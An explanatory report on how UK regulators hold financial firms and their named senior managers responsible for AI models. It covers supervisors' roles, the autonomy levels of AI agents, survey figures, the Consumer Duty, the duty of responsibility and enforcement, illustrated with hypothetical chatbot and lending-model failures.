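# Firm responsibility and human oversight of AI models in UK financial services

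## The regulators, the firms and the AI models in use

Banks, insurers, lenders and investment firms in the United Kingdom use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, screen payments for fraud, draft letters to customers and write software. UK regulators hold each firm responsible for the results of the AI models it uses, and they expect people at the firm to oversee those models. The rules that make firms responsible apply whatever technology a firm uses, and there is no separate rulebook for AI.

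### Who supervises what

The regulators use "firm" to mean a business authorised to carry on regulated financial activities, such as taking deposits, selling insurance or lending to consumers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is part of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank. It supervises the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, which essentially means their ability to take heavy losses and keep operating. Both regulators supervise high-street banks, while only the FCA supervises mortgage brokers and small consumer lenders.

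The Financial Policy Committee is also part of the Bank of England, but it does not supervise individual firms. It looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, and the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out what the committee is doing to remove or reduce them.

All three bodies can have reason to care about the same loan-scoring model. If the model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank's losses may reduce its capital, which concerns the PRA. If it rejects people who could repay, or accepts people who can't, the bank's treatment of customers concerns the FCA. And if twenty lenders use similar models that all start rejecting more applicants in the same week, credit becomes scarce across the country even though no single lender has done anything unusual, which is the kind of problem the Committee exists to address. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous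 financial AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Committee examined what could happen when many AI systems respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash.

Firms' use of AI also falls under the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces general consumer law. On 30 October 2026 both joined the FCA and the communications regulator, Ofcom, in publishing a statement on AI agents that act for individual users. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the four regulators took the view that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

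Neither the FCA nor the Bank of England seems eager to write AI rules for finance. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and testing schemes, proposes none. The FCA expects firms to apply the existing requirements, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) explained. The Bank seems a little more open to intervening. Its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter about an inquiry by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, promised to monitor adoption closely and to act "when justified". Regulated firms rarely ask for more regulation, and most of those at the meetings covered by the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) saw no need yet for detailed AI rules.

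The definition of "firm" excludes much of the AI that people consult about money. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information, rather than individual recommendations, currently fall outside regulation. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA's board, reported that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to redress.

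### Scoring models, language models and agents

"AI" covers software of quite different kinds, and a check that suits one can be useless for another.

A scoring model takes a fixed list of facts and returns a number. A lender's credit model, for example, takes an applicant's income, debts and missed payments and returns an estimated probability of default. The lender itself picks a cut-off, perhaps 8%, and refuses applicants above it. The same facts produce the same score until someone changes the model. Firms have used such models for decades, and Mills observes that many of these models had well-defined tasks and behaved predictably once in use.

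A large language model is trained on a very large amount of writing and produces text in response to text. A bank might use one to summarise a customer's complaint and draft an answer. The same model can also explain a mortgage term or write code, including for tasks its makers did not anticipate, and this breadth makes it harder to test. It may answer two similar questions differently, or give a fluent answer that is false. These faults may not matter much in a first draft, but they matter a great deal when the firm must show why it treated one customer differently from another.

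An AI agent is a system that takes actions to achieve a goal. It is typically a language model with access to tools and permission to use them, so that it can look up an account, fill in a form or start a payment. A firm might use an agent to collect the documents for a loan application, chase any that are missing and update the customer's record. These kinds of software can also be combined. The loan agent may get a score from a scoring model and then use its language model to write the refusal letter, so testing each part separately does not test how they work together.

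### Where the person stands

A person overseeing an AI system can be "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve or decide before an AI output takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the AI as it acts and can intervene. For example, a payment agent that waits for a person's click before sending money has a human in the loop. If the agent sends the money and shows the transfer on a supervisor's screen, the supervisor is on the loop and may be too late to stop that transfer, but may be able to stop the next one.

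Mills offers a finer scale, an "autonomy spectrum" of five roles for the human, and credits Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). For example, suppose a bank's fraud system flags a retired customer's attempt to send £4,000 to someone she has never paid before, and an analyst at the bank is handling the case.

In the operator role, the analyst uses AI as a tool. She asks a language model to summarise the last six months of the account, reads the summary, rings the customer and decides what to do. The main danger is that the summary is inaccurate.

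As a collaborator, she plans and works the case with the AI. The AI finds that four other pensioners paid the same recipient this week. She tells it that the customer reported a lost phone on Monday, and it revises its list of explanations.

The consultant's role is less clear, because the human is the consultant and the AI leads. The AI investigates, compares holding the payment with releasing it, recommends a hold, and asks the analyst for guidance when it needs it. Mills's accounts of this role are not quite consistent. In the executive summary the human still decides, whereas later in the review the system carries out tasks and seeks guidance "when necessary". The difference matters to a bank that must say afterwards who decided to hold the payment. In both the collaborator's and the consultant's role, Mills sees a risk that people rely on the AI too much and challenge it too little.

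When the analyst acts as an approver, the hold, the message to the customer and the internal report are already prepared, and she authorises or rejects them. Mills requires her authority only for "key steps", so someone at the bank has to decide in advance which steps are key, and much of the arrangement's safety depends on that decision.

As an observer, she no longer handles the alert. The AI holds or releases payments around the clock, within limits the bank has set, such as holding no payment for longer than a day, and logs its actions. She watches the results and steps in if something looks wrong. By the time she reads about this customer, the £4,000 may be gone. Mills associates the hardest problems with this role: whether the customer consented, who is accountable, whether anyone can reconstruct the decision, and how the customer gets redress.

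Roughly, the first four roles keep a human in the loop and the observer role puts one on the loop, though a loosely run consultant or approver arrangement can shift from in the loop to on the loop without anyone announcing it. Mills expects firms to automate routine actions that they can easily reverse, and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high in value or matter to a customer's outcome. He does not predict that every task will move all the way to the observer role.

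One reason to expect change is that AI agents can now complete much longer tasks alone. Mills cites measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take a person, this rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These were software tasks, and a bank could not run payments on a system that succeeds half the time, so the figures are better evidence that agents are improving than that they are ready for such work.

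Mills separates a system's autonomy from how little people do, so the spectrum is more than a scale of human involvement. Many products that vendors label "agentic" are older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy, whereas a genuine agent works out for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask for help. For example, a rule that blocks every payment above £10,000 to a new recipient is completely automatic, and staff may only see its results afterwards, much as an observer would. But a programmer fixed everything the rule can do, and a reviewer can check it by reading it. An agent with the same job might handle two such payments differently for reasons that nobody wrote down. An agent can also have wide freedom in how it investigates and still need a person's approval before it takes any action involving money.

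### How widely firms use AI

The Bank of England and the FCA survey the industry about AI every two years. They published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), on 26 October 2026. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) reported the main results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

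It is easy to miss that the 80% applies to only some of the 196 firms surveyed. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives it as a share of "survey respondents" after mentioning only the 196. A reader would infer that about 157 firms had deployed agents, but the full survey counted about 84.

Firms could report agents at more than one level of autonomy:

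| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

So the headline about broadly autonomous agents is based on about two firms. It shows that such agents were rare among these respondents in the summer of 2026, but little more. The 46% is harder to interpret because agents that act within predefined rules may include some of the relabelled workflows that Mills describes. If so, part of the apparent boom in agents is ordinary automation that has been renamed.

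Firms used agents mostly for internal work, most commonly office productivity and coding. About 16% of firms in the full survey used them for automated customer communications, or 34% counting planned deployments. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Lewis Silkin noted that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those with high materiality, the ones that matter most to the business. Counting firms doesn't show this concentration, because a bank with hundreds of systems and a broker with one chatbot each count once.

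The regulators advised against directly comparing the 86% with the 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), because both the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, so the later group was two-thirds larger. Taking part was also voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* while the survey was open. Firms with a lot of AI to describe may be keener to answer, but a wider call for responses may also bring in small firms that have hardly any. Without knowing which effect was stronger, it is impossible to tell whether the apparent rise of 11 percentage points in two years is too high or too low. Neither percentage describes the whole sector.

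The 2026 figure of 2% is a share of firms, so it can't be compared with the 2% for full autonomy in the 2024 survey, which was a share of AI uses. The match is a coincidence and isn't evidence of whether autonomy has stayed the same.

Generative AI, the hardest kind of AI to test, is now the most common kind in reported use. It includes large language models and made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. In 2024, foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI runs) made up 17% of reported uses. The categories don't match exactly, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

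### Two claims behind the arrangement

The UK approach depends partly on the claim that regulators can hold a firm responsible for its AI, and named individuals too through the Senior Managers Regime, even when nobody at the firm fully understands the model. This is common. Finextra reported that, in a 2024 survey, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Assigning responsibility on paper is easy, but it is less obvious that a firm can meet its duties with a model it cannot explain, or that a regulator could show that it had failed to.

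The second claim is that human review catches what automated checks miss. The FCA asks for "meaningful" oversight rather than box-ticking, which suggests that it has seen some box-ticking. Firms at the Bank's roundtables said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Mills describes oversight as "not a simple safeguard", since reviewers may have too many cases, too little information or too much faith in the model. The analyst with the £4,000 alert may be the only person who can notice that the AI has misread it. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, the bank can name who approved the decision but is no better protected against the AI's mistakes.

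## How the rules make a firm answerable for its AI

Suppose a woman has missed two payments on a £6,000 personal loan. She asks her bank's chatbot, which runs on a large language model, whether she can pay less for a few months. The chatbot replies that no help is available for customers in arrears. In fact, the bank has a team that arranges reduced payments and would have frozen her interest if she had rung. She believes the chatbot, borrows from a payday lender to catch up, and ends the year deeper in debt.

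The bank is responsible for that answer, even though nobody there wrote it and probably nobody saw it. The rules that make it responsible mostly predate chatbots.

### From the bank's licence to the chatbot's answer

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime to carry on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption. When a bank with permission to lend uses a chatbot to deal with a borrower about her loan, the chatbot has no permission of its own and is part of the bank's business, much as a call-centre script or a standard letter would be. The bank must also keep meeting the "threshold conditions" for authorisation, which include having suitable resources and being a business that the regulators can supervise effectively. A bank is very unlikely to lose its authorisation over one bad chatbot, but a bank that could not tell its supervisors how it deals with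 borrowers would struggle to meet the condition on effective supervision.

Authorised firms must follow the FCA's Principles for Businesses, twelve short, very general rules. Principle 3 requires a firm to take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs, with adequate risk management systems. Principle 11 requires it to be open with its regulators, so a bank that discovers its chatbot has misled thousands of borrowers must report it. Principle 12, the Consumer Duty, has since 2023 required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

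The systems and controls rules add detail to Principle 3. *The FCA's approach to AI*, a guide by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, lists the chapters that bear on AI: general organisation, risk control, outsourcing, operational risk and operational resilience. If the bank launched the chatbot without testing it on questions about arrears, or didn't monitor its answers afterwards, it may have broken these rules before the woman used the chatbot, and a supervisor can act on such weak controls before any customer is harmed.

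The Consumer Duty covers what happened to the borrower. Its three "cross-cutting" rules apply to everything a firm does for retail customers. The firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. The Duty also sets requirements for four outcomes, which the FCA's *Consumer understanding* lists as products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. The chatbot's answer most obviously damages consumer support, since the borrower needed support and did not get it. The answer also misled her, which concerns consumer understanding, and a lender could easily foresee the harm of the extra debt.

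The Duty also applies after launch. The FCA's *Consumer Duty implementation* explains that boards and managers must use data to satisfy themselves that customers' outcomes are consistent with the Duty, and must act when those outcomes are poor. They can't wait for the FCA to intervene. So even if the bank's launch was faultless, it could still break the Duty by ignoring six months of transcripts in which borrowers give up.

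The most specific requirement is in the FCA's consumer credit rules. Lenders must treat borrowers in arrears with forbearance and due consideration, for example by accepting smaller payments for a while or suspending interest. This applies whether the borrower deals with a member of staff, a website or a language model.

One false answer may not be enough to breach the broader rules. The FCA judges compliance with the Duty by what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm, and under its Handbook a firm doesn't breach Principle 3 merely by failing to prevent an unforeseeable risk. The FCA has to show some fault. A bank might therefore reply that it tested the chatbot on thousands of arrears questions, checked samples every week, found this error within days and compensated the woman. That could be a good defence, but it concerns the bank's own care. The bank would also struggle to argue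 that the risk was unforeseeable, because buyers of language models know by now that the models can produce fluent false answers.

### Why the model cannot be the defendant

A firm cannot defend a breach of these rules by blaming its AI model, because the rules impose duties on the firm, and under current law a model cannot have duties.

AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Parliament could in principle make some AI systems legal persons, as companies already are despite having no minds or bodies. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raised this as a radical option in a July 2025 paper on AI and the law but did not recommend it. The main argument in favour is that it could address "liability gaps", where an autonomous system causes harm and no existing person is legally liable, perhaps because nobody intended the harm or could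 have foreseen it. An argument against is that developers and users could shift the blame for harm onto the AI system.

The second argument seems particularly strong in finance. Unlike a company, a chatbot has no assets from which to pay a fine, so somebody would have to fund or insure it, and a bank would have an incentive to put in less money than would cover the harm its chatbot could do. The gap in liability is also smaller in finance than elsewhere, because there is always an authorised firm, and most of its duties apply whether or not anyone intended harm.

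In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had wrongly told that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision isn't binding in the UK, but a British bank would probably do no better with the same argument.

David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, told MPs on 15 October 2025 that "I did not understand it" is not a defence, because a firm should understand what it is deploying, or what it is seeking to achieve (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). By that standard, a bank that admits responsibility for its chatbot could not defend itself by saying it didn't understand how the model worked.

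The "or" in that answer matters because the second standard is much easier to meet than the first. Nobody could fully meet the first for a large language model if it means knowing why the model produced one sentence rather than another, but a bank can know that it wants borrowers in arrears to reach the arrears team. If the second is enough, regulators can hold firms responsible for models that nobody fully understands, but they have also accepted that firms will use such models.

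Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, took a more demanding view at the same hearing, saying that the understanding a firm needs should rise with the risk. He agreed that no one fully understands what goes on inside these models. He said a partial understanding may be enough for a research assistant, but a firm that uses AI for something material needs an "almost full" one. He suggested that firms limit what a model can do, look for surprising behaviour, compare the model with a simplified version of itself and keep a kill switch. It isn't clear that these measures would give a firm an almost full understanding of a language model, and they may be closer to a way of managing without one.

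It isn't clear how well firms think they understand their models. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank of England, first told the committee that only 34% of firms in a survey felt they fully understood their models, but later said that 34% reported they did not. The first version fits better with the survey's finding that nearly half reported only a partial understanding.

### How supervisors check a model without opening it

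Geale does not expect FCA supervisors to examine individual models. "They are not coders," he told the Treasury Committee. They look at what the firm designed a product to do, what comes out at the other end, and what controls the firm has in between. They also watch complaints, cases at the Financial Ombudsman Service and trends in sales, to which Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, added social media. For the chatbot, the enquiry might look like this:

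| Rule | How the bank could have broken it | What a supervisor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and controls | It launched the chatbot without testing arrears questions, or nobody monitored the answers | Test results, minutes of the approval, a log of changes to the model |
| Duty: products and services | It never considered borrowers in difficulty when designing the chatbot | Design papers that describe the intended users and results |
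| Duty: consumer understanding | The chatbot gave borrowers misleading answers | Transcripts, and any tests of what customers understood |
| Duty: consumer support | Borrowers could not get from the chatbot to the arrears team | The share of arrears conversations that staff took over |
| Consumer credit: arrears | Borrowers who used the chatbot got no forbearance | Their later payments, charges and defaults |

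None of this evidence requires access to the model's inner workings. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 borrowers in arrears who ring the bank get a reduced payment plan, compared with 90 of every 1,000 who use the chatbot. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as people with milder problems preferring the chatbot. But the bank must find out why the rates differ, and a supervisor who has never trained a model can ask it to explain.

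The approach resembles how regulators already supervise banks. Mutton pointed out that the Bank cannot check every position in a trading book, so it checks the framework around the book. He thought no approach could avoid all errors, and he stressed how firms respond when something goes wrong.

The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the FCA would notice if a rogue piece of data got into a model. Geale said he did not think it would. He said the FCA would look at the outcomes and, if they were wrong, expect the firm to put matters right and then trace the cause. Under this approach, some customers will generally have suffered before the FCA learns of the problem, and the firm has to find the cause.

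How much this matters depends on how visible the harm is. If a faulty model takes a payment twice, thousands of customers will complain within days. But the woman with the loan does not know she has anything to complain about. Complaints are a poor way to find customers who believed a false answer, so the bank will only find her by reading transcripts or comparing groups of borrowers. A supervisor that judges firms by outcomes therefore relies heavily on them having measured the right ones.

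Another weakness is that good results can last for years and then stop. Chris Coghlan, an MP on the committee, said the hearing gave him slight déjà vu, because in 2007 he had audited models of complex mortgage securities at an investment bank without having a clue what was in them. Hall replied that those models relied on the assumption that different mortgages were unlikely to fail together. When American borrowers all got into trouble at once, the firms that lost most had not realised how much depended on that assumption. A lending model built in years of low unemployment could have the same flaw, and a supervisor who looked only at its results would find them excellent. Hall proposed stress-testing models and deliberately searching for conditions in which they fail, in effect conceding that watching outcomes isn't enough for the riskiest uses.

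The FCA examines some systems more closely before launch, through its testing schemes. Rusu gave the example of a firm turning an old typed chatbot into a conversational one. The firm would add guardrails so that the chatbot told customers who asked about their personal situation that it could not advise on it. This is sensible for preventing unauthorised financial advice, but it could leave a customer in arrears without help unless the chatbot also passed her to a member of staff. The FCA's close scrutiny might catch this problem, but few firms receive it. The schemes are voluntary, Rusu said the FCA accepts about 30% of applicants, and Geale said it regulates around 50,000 firms.

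### Sanctions, and whether anyone has faced one for AI

If the FCA concludes that the bank broke the rules, it can act without going to court. It can require information and make the bank pay for an independent expert's report. It can restrict the bank's business, for example by stopping the chatbot from answering questions about arrears. It can order compensation, publish a censure or impose a fine, with no legal upper limit. As a last resort, it can cancel the bank's permission. The woman can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but the FCA chose not to give customers a right to sue for breaches of the Consumer Duty.

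To calculate a fine, the FCA first takes away any profit from the breach, then sets a figure for seriousness, often between 0% and 20% of the revenue from the relevant business. It adjusts this figure for how the firm behaved and for deterrence, and takes off 30% if the firm settles early. If the bank earned £50 million from the affected loans during the breach and the FCA chose 10%, the fine would be £5 million, or £3.5 million after an early settlement.

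Compensation can cost a firm far more than the fine. In 2024 the FCA fined HSBC about £6.3 million over its treatment of customers in arrears, and the bank paid around £185 million in redress. That year the FCA also fined TSB £10.9 million for similar failings, and TSB paid £99.9 million in redress. These failings came before the Consumer Duty and were not about AI, but they show that firms can already face fines and redress bills for telling struggling borrowers the wrong thing on a large scale.

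The FCA often acts without imposing a fine. Geale told the Treasury Committee that the FCA had pushed banks to explain savings rates more clearly and had seen customers move to better accounts, without enforcement action. He also knew of no concluded enforcement action under the Duty over how firms explained their decisions to consumers.

There appears to be no published case of a UK regulator sanctioning a firm for the conduct of an AI model. In October 2025 Geale was not aware of the FCA even intervening with a firm specifically because its managers were not on top of their AI. A year later, National Law Review's account of the FCA's latest publication on AI cited no such case, although a law firm warning its clients would have had good reason to. This evidence is not conclusive, especially as supervisors can settle matters with a firm in private.

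The FCA has already held firms responsible for failures involving older kinds of software. Geale said it had taken enforcement action against a high-cost, short-term lender, which he didn't name, that did not adequately understand its algorithm and whose customers got poor results. In 2021 the FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in the automated systems it used to detect money laundering, including poor testing of their settings and data. In 2024 it fined Starling Bank £29 million, partly because the bank's automated screening had for years checked customers against only a fraction of the official sanctions list.

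These cases support the claim that regulators can hold a firm responsible for an automated system, but they were relatively easy to prove because a fault such as names missing from a list is easy to understand. With a language model, the only fault may be a tendency to answer certain questions badly, and the FCA would have to build its case from patterns in the answers or from the firm's lack of controls. The records in the table above suggest that it could, though nobody has yet shown this in a contested case.

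The lack of AI cases so far is weak evidence about whether the approach works, because enforcement is slow. HSBC's failings over arrears ended in 2018 and TSB's in 2020, but neither bank was fined until 2024. Most firms have used generative AI for less time than those gaps of four to six years. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reported that lawyers expected tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found failings at more than 200 companies. Lawyers tend to predict enforcement, which brings them work, but a first AI case within a few years would not be surprising.

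### The argument over "wait and see"

In its report of 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee argued that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what senior managers must do to answer for harm that AI causes. It also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests specific to AI. The committee published their replies on 16 April.

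In the Bank of England's reply, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected the "wait and see" label. She listed a 2022 discussion paper with the FCA, principles for managing model risk that the PRA issued to banks in 2023, an AI consortium with industry, roundtables, surveys and work with foreign regulators. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and described scenario analysis already under way, but did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test. She said the Bank would keep its technology-neutral approach under review, including whether AI needs further "guardrails".

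Most of this long list is research and discussion. The 2023 principles are the main item that sets out how banks should run their models, and they cover models of every kind. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether close monitoring counts as action, and less about the facts. The Bank defends itself by saying it found no systemic risk from the advanced AI that firms were using. Yet Breeden also wrote that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". If they do, MPs will reasonably ask why the preparation didn't include more requirements.

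The FCA argues that AI-specific rules would soon be wrong. Rusu told the committee that the FCA might have treated credit decisions as too risky for AI, and would then have had to reverse itself after seeing customers do better with it. Hall also favoured neutrality, because a firm that adopts new technology knows that the regulator's expectations have not changed. That is true, but a firm can know that it must deliver a good outcome without knowing what will count as enough care when a model is involved. The committee wanted the FCA to reduce this uncertainty.

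Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October 2026 that the FCA still wanted to make full use of its existing powers before seeking new ones over AI. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* noted that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime would not change after that review, though the law firm expected clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) called the FCA's approach "mid-Atlantic", with fewer detailed rules than the EU and a firmer insistence on existing duties than the United States.

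In March 2026, the FCA promised a set of examples. It gathered views through an online survey and published the examples on 19 October. Rusu launched them the same day in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the examples are 20 short case studies across the Consumer Duty, governance and operational resilience. They cover AI that a firm builds, buys, receives as part of another product or gives to staff to support decisions.

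The FCA's findings on consumers are closely relevant to the arrears chatbot. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reported that one firm's chatbot used a live list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who might need a human adviser. Other firms excluded vulnerable customers by default, exaggerated what their tools could do, or launched automated services without enough testing. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) highlighted the FCA's criticism of inflexible automated journeys and its warning against relying too much on untested language models to spot vulnerability.

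Some firms had also assumed that AI-written text was clear without checking whether different groups of customers understood it. National Law Review described one firm that did better by first testing its new complaint responses on a sample of consumers. In the case of the woman with the loan, the bank needed to test whether the answer was true and whether she reached the right team. Testing for clarity would not have helped her, since "no help is available" is already clear.

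The FCA does not expect firms to give customers a technical account of a complex model. Customers should know when a firm is using AI, what the AI does, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that in November the FCA similarly warned firms to communicate transparently about AI agents.

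The October examples create no new requirements, so a firm can ignore one without breaking any rule, but they may still matter in a dispute. For example, a bank that launches an untested arrears chatbot in 2027 will find it harder to argue that a prudent firm could not have foreseen the problem, because the FCA has already published a warning about untested automated services. Mondaq read the document as a sign that AI was becoming a higher priority for supervisors and advised firms to check their policies against it.

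The publication only partly meets the committee's request. It arrived ten weeks before the deadline and is practical, but the FCA calls the examples illustrative and "non-exhaustive", whereas the committee had asked for comprehensive guidance. A manager designing the arrears chatbot would learn to define the customers' need, test the tool on vulnerable people, provide a route to staff and monitor the results. She would not learn what rate of false answers the FCA would tolerate, how many transcripts to check, or whether a language model should be answering questions about arrears at all. There may be no single right answer for every firm, and a fixed error rate could quickly become a target or go out of date. The FCA has promised to update the examples as the technology changes. Until it updates them or brings a case, each bank has to decide for itself how much care is enough, and customers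 may discover that a bank was wrong before the bank does.

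## How named senior managers answer for AI

When the FCA fines a bank, the bank's shareholders bear the cost, though few of them had any say in which models it used. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that regulators could seldom penalise the bankers in charge, because so many committees shared each decision that no individual seemed responsible. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people personally accountable for defined parts of a firm. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other firms since 2019. Mills suggests that it could also restrain a race to adopt AI, because a firm chasing growth might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a manager would find it harder to dismiss a personal penalty that way.

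Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide personal loan applications. The model estimates each applicant's income from payments into a current account. After some months it starts to count transfers from people's own savings as earnings, and the bank lends to 3,000 people who can't afford the repayments. The bank has probably broken the FCA's rules on checking affordability, but whether its head of lending has done anything wrong is a separate question.

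### From approval to a personal penalty

The bank had to get a regulator's approval before the head of lending could take the job. The regulator had to be satisfied that she was fit and proper, which covers her honesty, competence and financial soundness. She did not have to pass an exam in machine learning, so her approval is little evidence of whether she can judge a model.

The application included a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she answers for. The bank also keeps a map of how its senior managers' responsibilities fit together, and those responsibilities must together cover everything the bank does. If her statement makes her responsible for consumer lending, she is responsible for the lending model too, even if the statement never mentions AI.

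Once in the job, a senior manager must follow the conduct rules. Some apply to nearly all staff, such as the duties to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Four more apply only to senior managers. She must take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is under effective control, and that it complies with regulation. If she delegates, she must choose a suitable person and oversee the work. She must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to hear. In an article on AI and individual accountability, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard stresses that the FCA looks for "personal culpability", meaning that she acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard.

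Separately, the Financial Services and Markets Act places a "duty of responsibility" on her. To penalise her under it, a regulator must prove that:

1. the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
2. she was a senior manager at the time;
3. she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
4. she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

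In the lending case the first three are fairly easy to prove, so the argument would be about the fourth. Parliament originally planned to make senior bankers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this in 2016 before any regulator had used it. The change matters especially for AI. If nobody can work out why the model began to misread savings transfers, that doesn't count against her by itself, because the regulator still has to identify something she should have done.

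If it succeeds, it can fine her any amount, censure her publicly, restrict or suspend her approval, or ban her from such work. FCA rules forbid the bank from paying the fine for her.

### What counts as reasonable steps

Under its published enforcement policy, the FCA asks what a competent manager would have done at the time, in that job and in those circumstances, without the benefit of hindsight. The policy lists many factors, and the PRA's are similar. Applied to the head of lending, they might look like this:

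| What the FCA considers | What it could mean for the lending model |
|---|---|
| The manager's role, and the size and complexity of the business | The FCA would expect more of her if the model decides 200,000 applications a year than if it sorts a few hundred for staff |
| Whether she took care over the information she had and reached a reasonable conclusion | She read the test results for people with irregular incomes as well as the average accuracy |
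| Whether she informed herself about the activity and got expert advice where she needed it | She knew what data the model used and where it was likely to fail, and asked someone other than its builders to test it |
| What she knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns | She had read the FCA's October 2026 warnings about automated services that firms had not tested enough |
| How she checked governance and risk controls, including when she took over | If she inherited the model, she found out who had approved it and when anyone had last tested it |
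| Whether she assessed the risks of expanding the business | Before raising the largest loan from £5,000 to £15,000, she asked how the model performed on larger loans |
| Whether she delegated sensibly and kept overseeing the work | The head of data science ran the model, but she read his reports and questioned odd results |
| Whether reporting lines were clear and worked | Staff who saw borrowers miss their very first payment knew whom to tell |
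| Whether the firm reviewed its staff's competence | The bank checked that underwriters who could overrule the model knew when to do so |
| Whether she dealt with suspected problems promptly | When early missed payments doubled, she restricted the model within days |
| Whether she handed over properly when people changed jobs | She left her successor a list of the model's known faults |
| Whether she met her other legal obligations | If she sat on the board, she also complied with her duties as a company director |

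Most of these concern ordinary management, so a regulator could judge them from emails, minutes and reports without knowing much about machine learning. The tests she commissioned would be some of her best evidence.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example. A manager introduces an AI tool with imperfect safeguards. It did well in a pilot, but advisers have warned that it may behave unexpectedly because of limits nobody can yet overcome. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days, and in 95% of cases customers get the same result as before. In the other 5% it fails badly and causes serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but thinks the question is arguable.

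The answer depends on more than the percentages. Five per cent of 100,000 decisions is 5,000 people, and the manager may or may not have had reason to expect close to that many. The advisers' warning could help either side, since it shows that the manager sought advice and that the harm was foreseeable. Much would also depend on whether the tool could have passed doubtful cases to staff, and how soon the manager acted once complaints arrived. Whatever the answer, the firm could still owe those 5,000 customers compensation.

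### Which managers usually hold AI

Responsibility for AI often falls to the chief operations function, because its holder normally runs a firm's technology. The chief risk function normally covers the controls on the risks the firm takes. Addleshaw Goddard, which identifies these two roles, adds that the manager whose business uses the tool remains responsible too. When the chair of the Treasury Committee suggested that the chief executive and the chief risk officer would primarily be accountable, David Geale of the FCA replied that the head of the business unit could also be.

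For the lending model, the chief operations officer might answer for keeping the software running, the chief risk officer for lending limits and for challenging the model's results, and the head of lending for the loans themselves. Mistakes seem most likely where one manager's work affects another's. For example, the technology team might install a routine software update that changes how the model reads bank statements, while the head of lending assumes nothing about her loans has changed.

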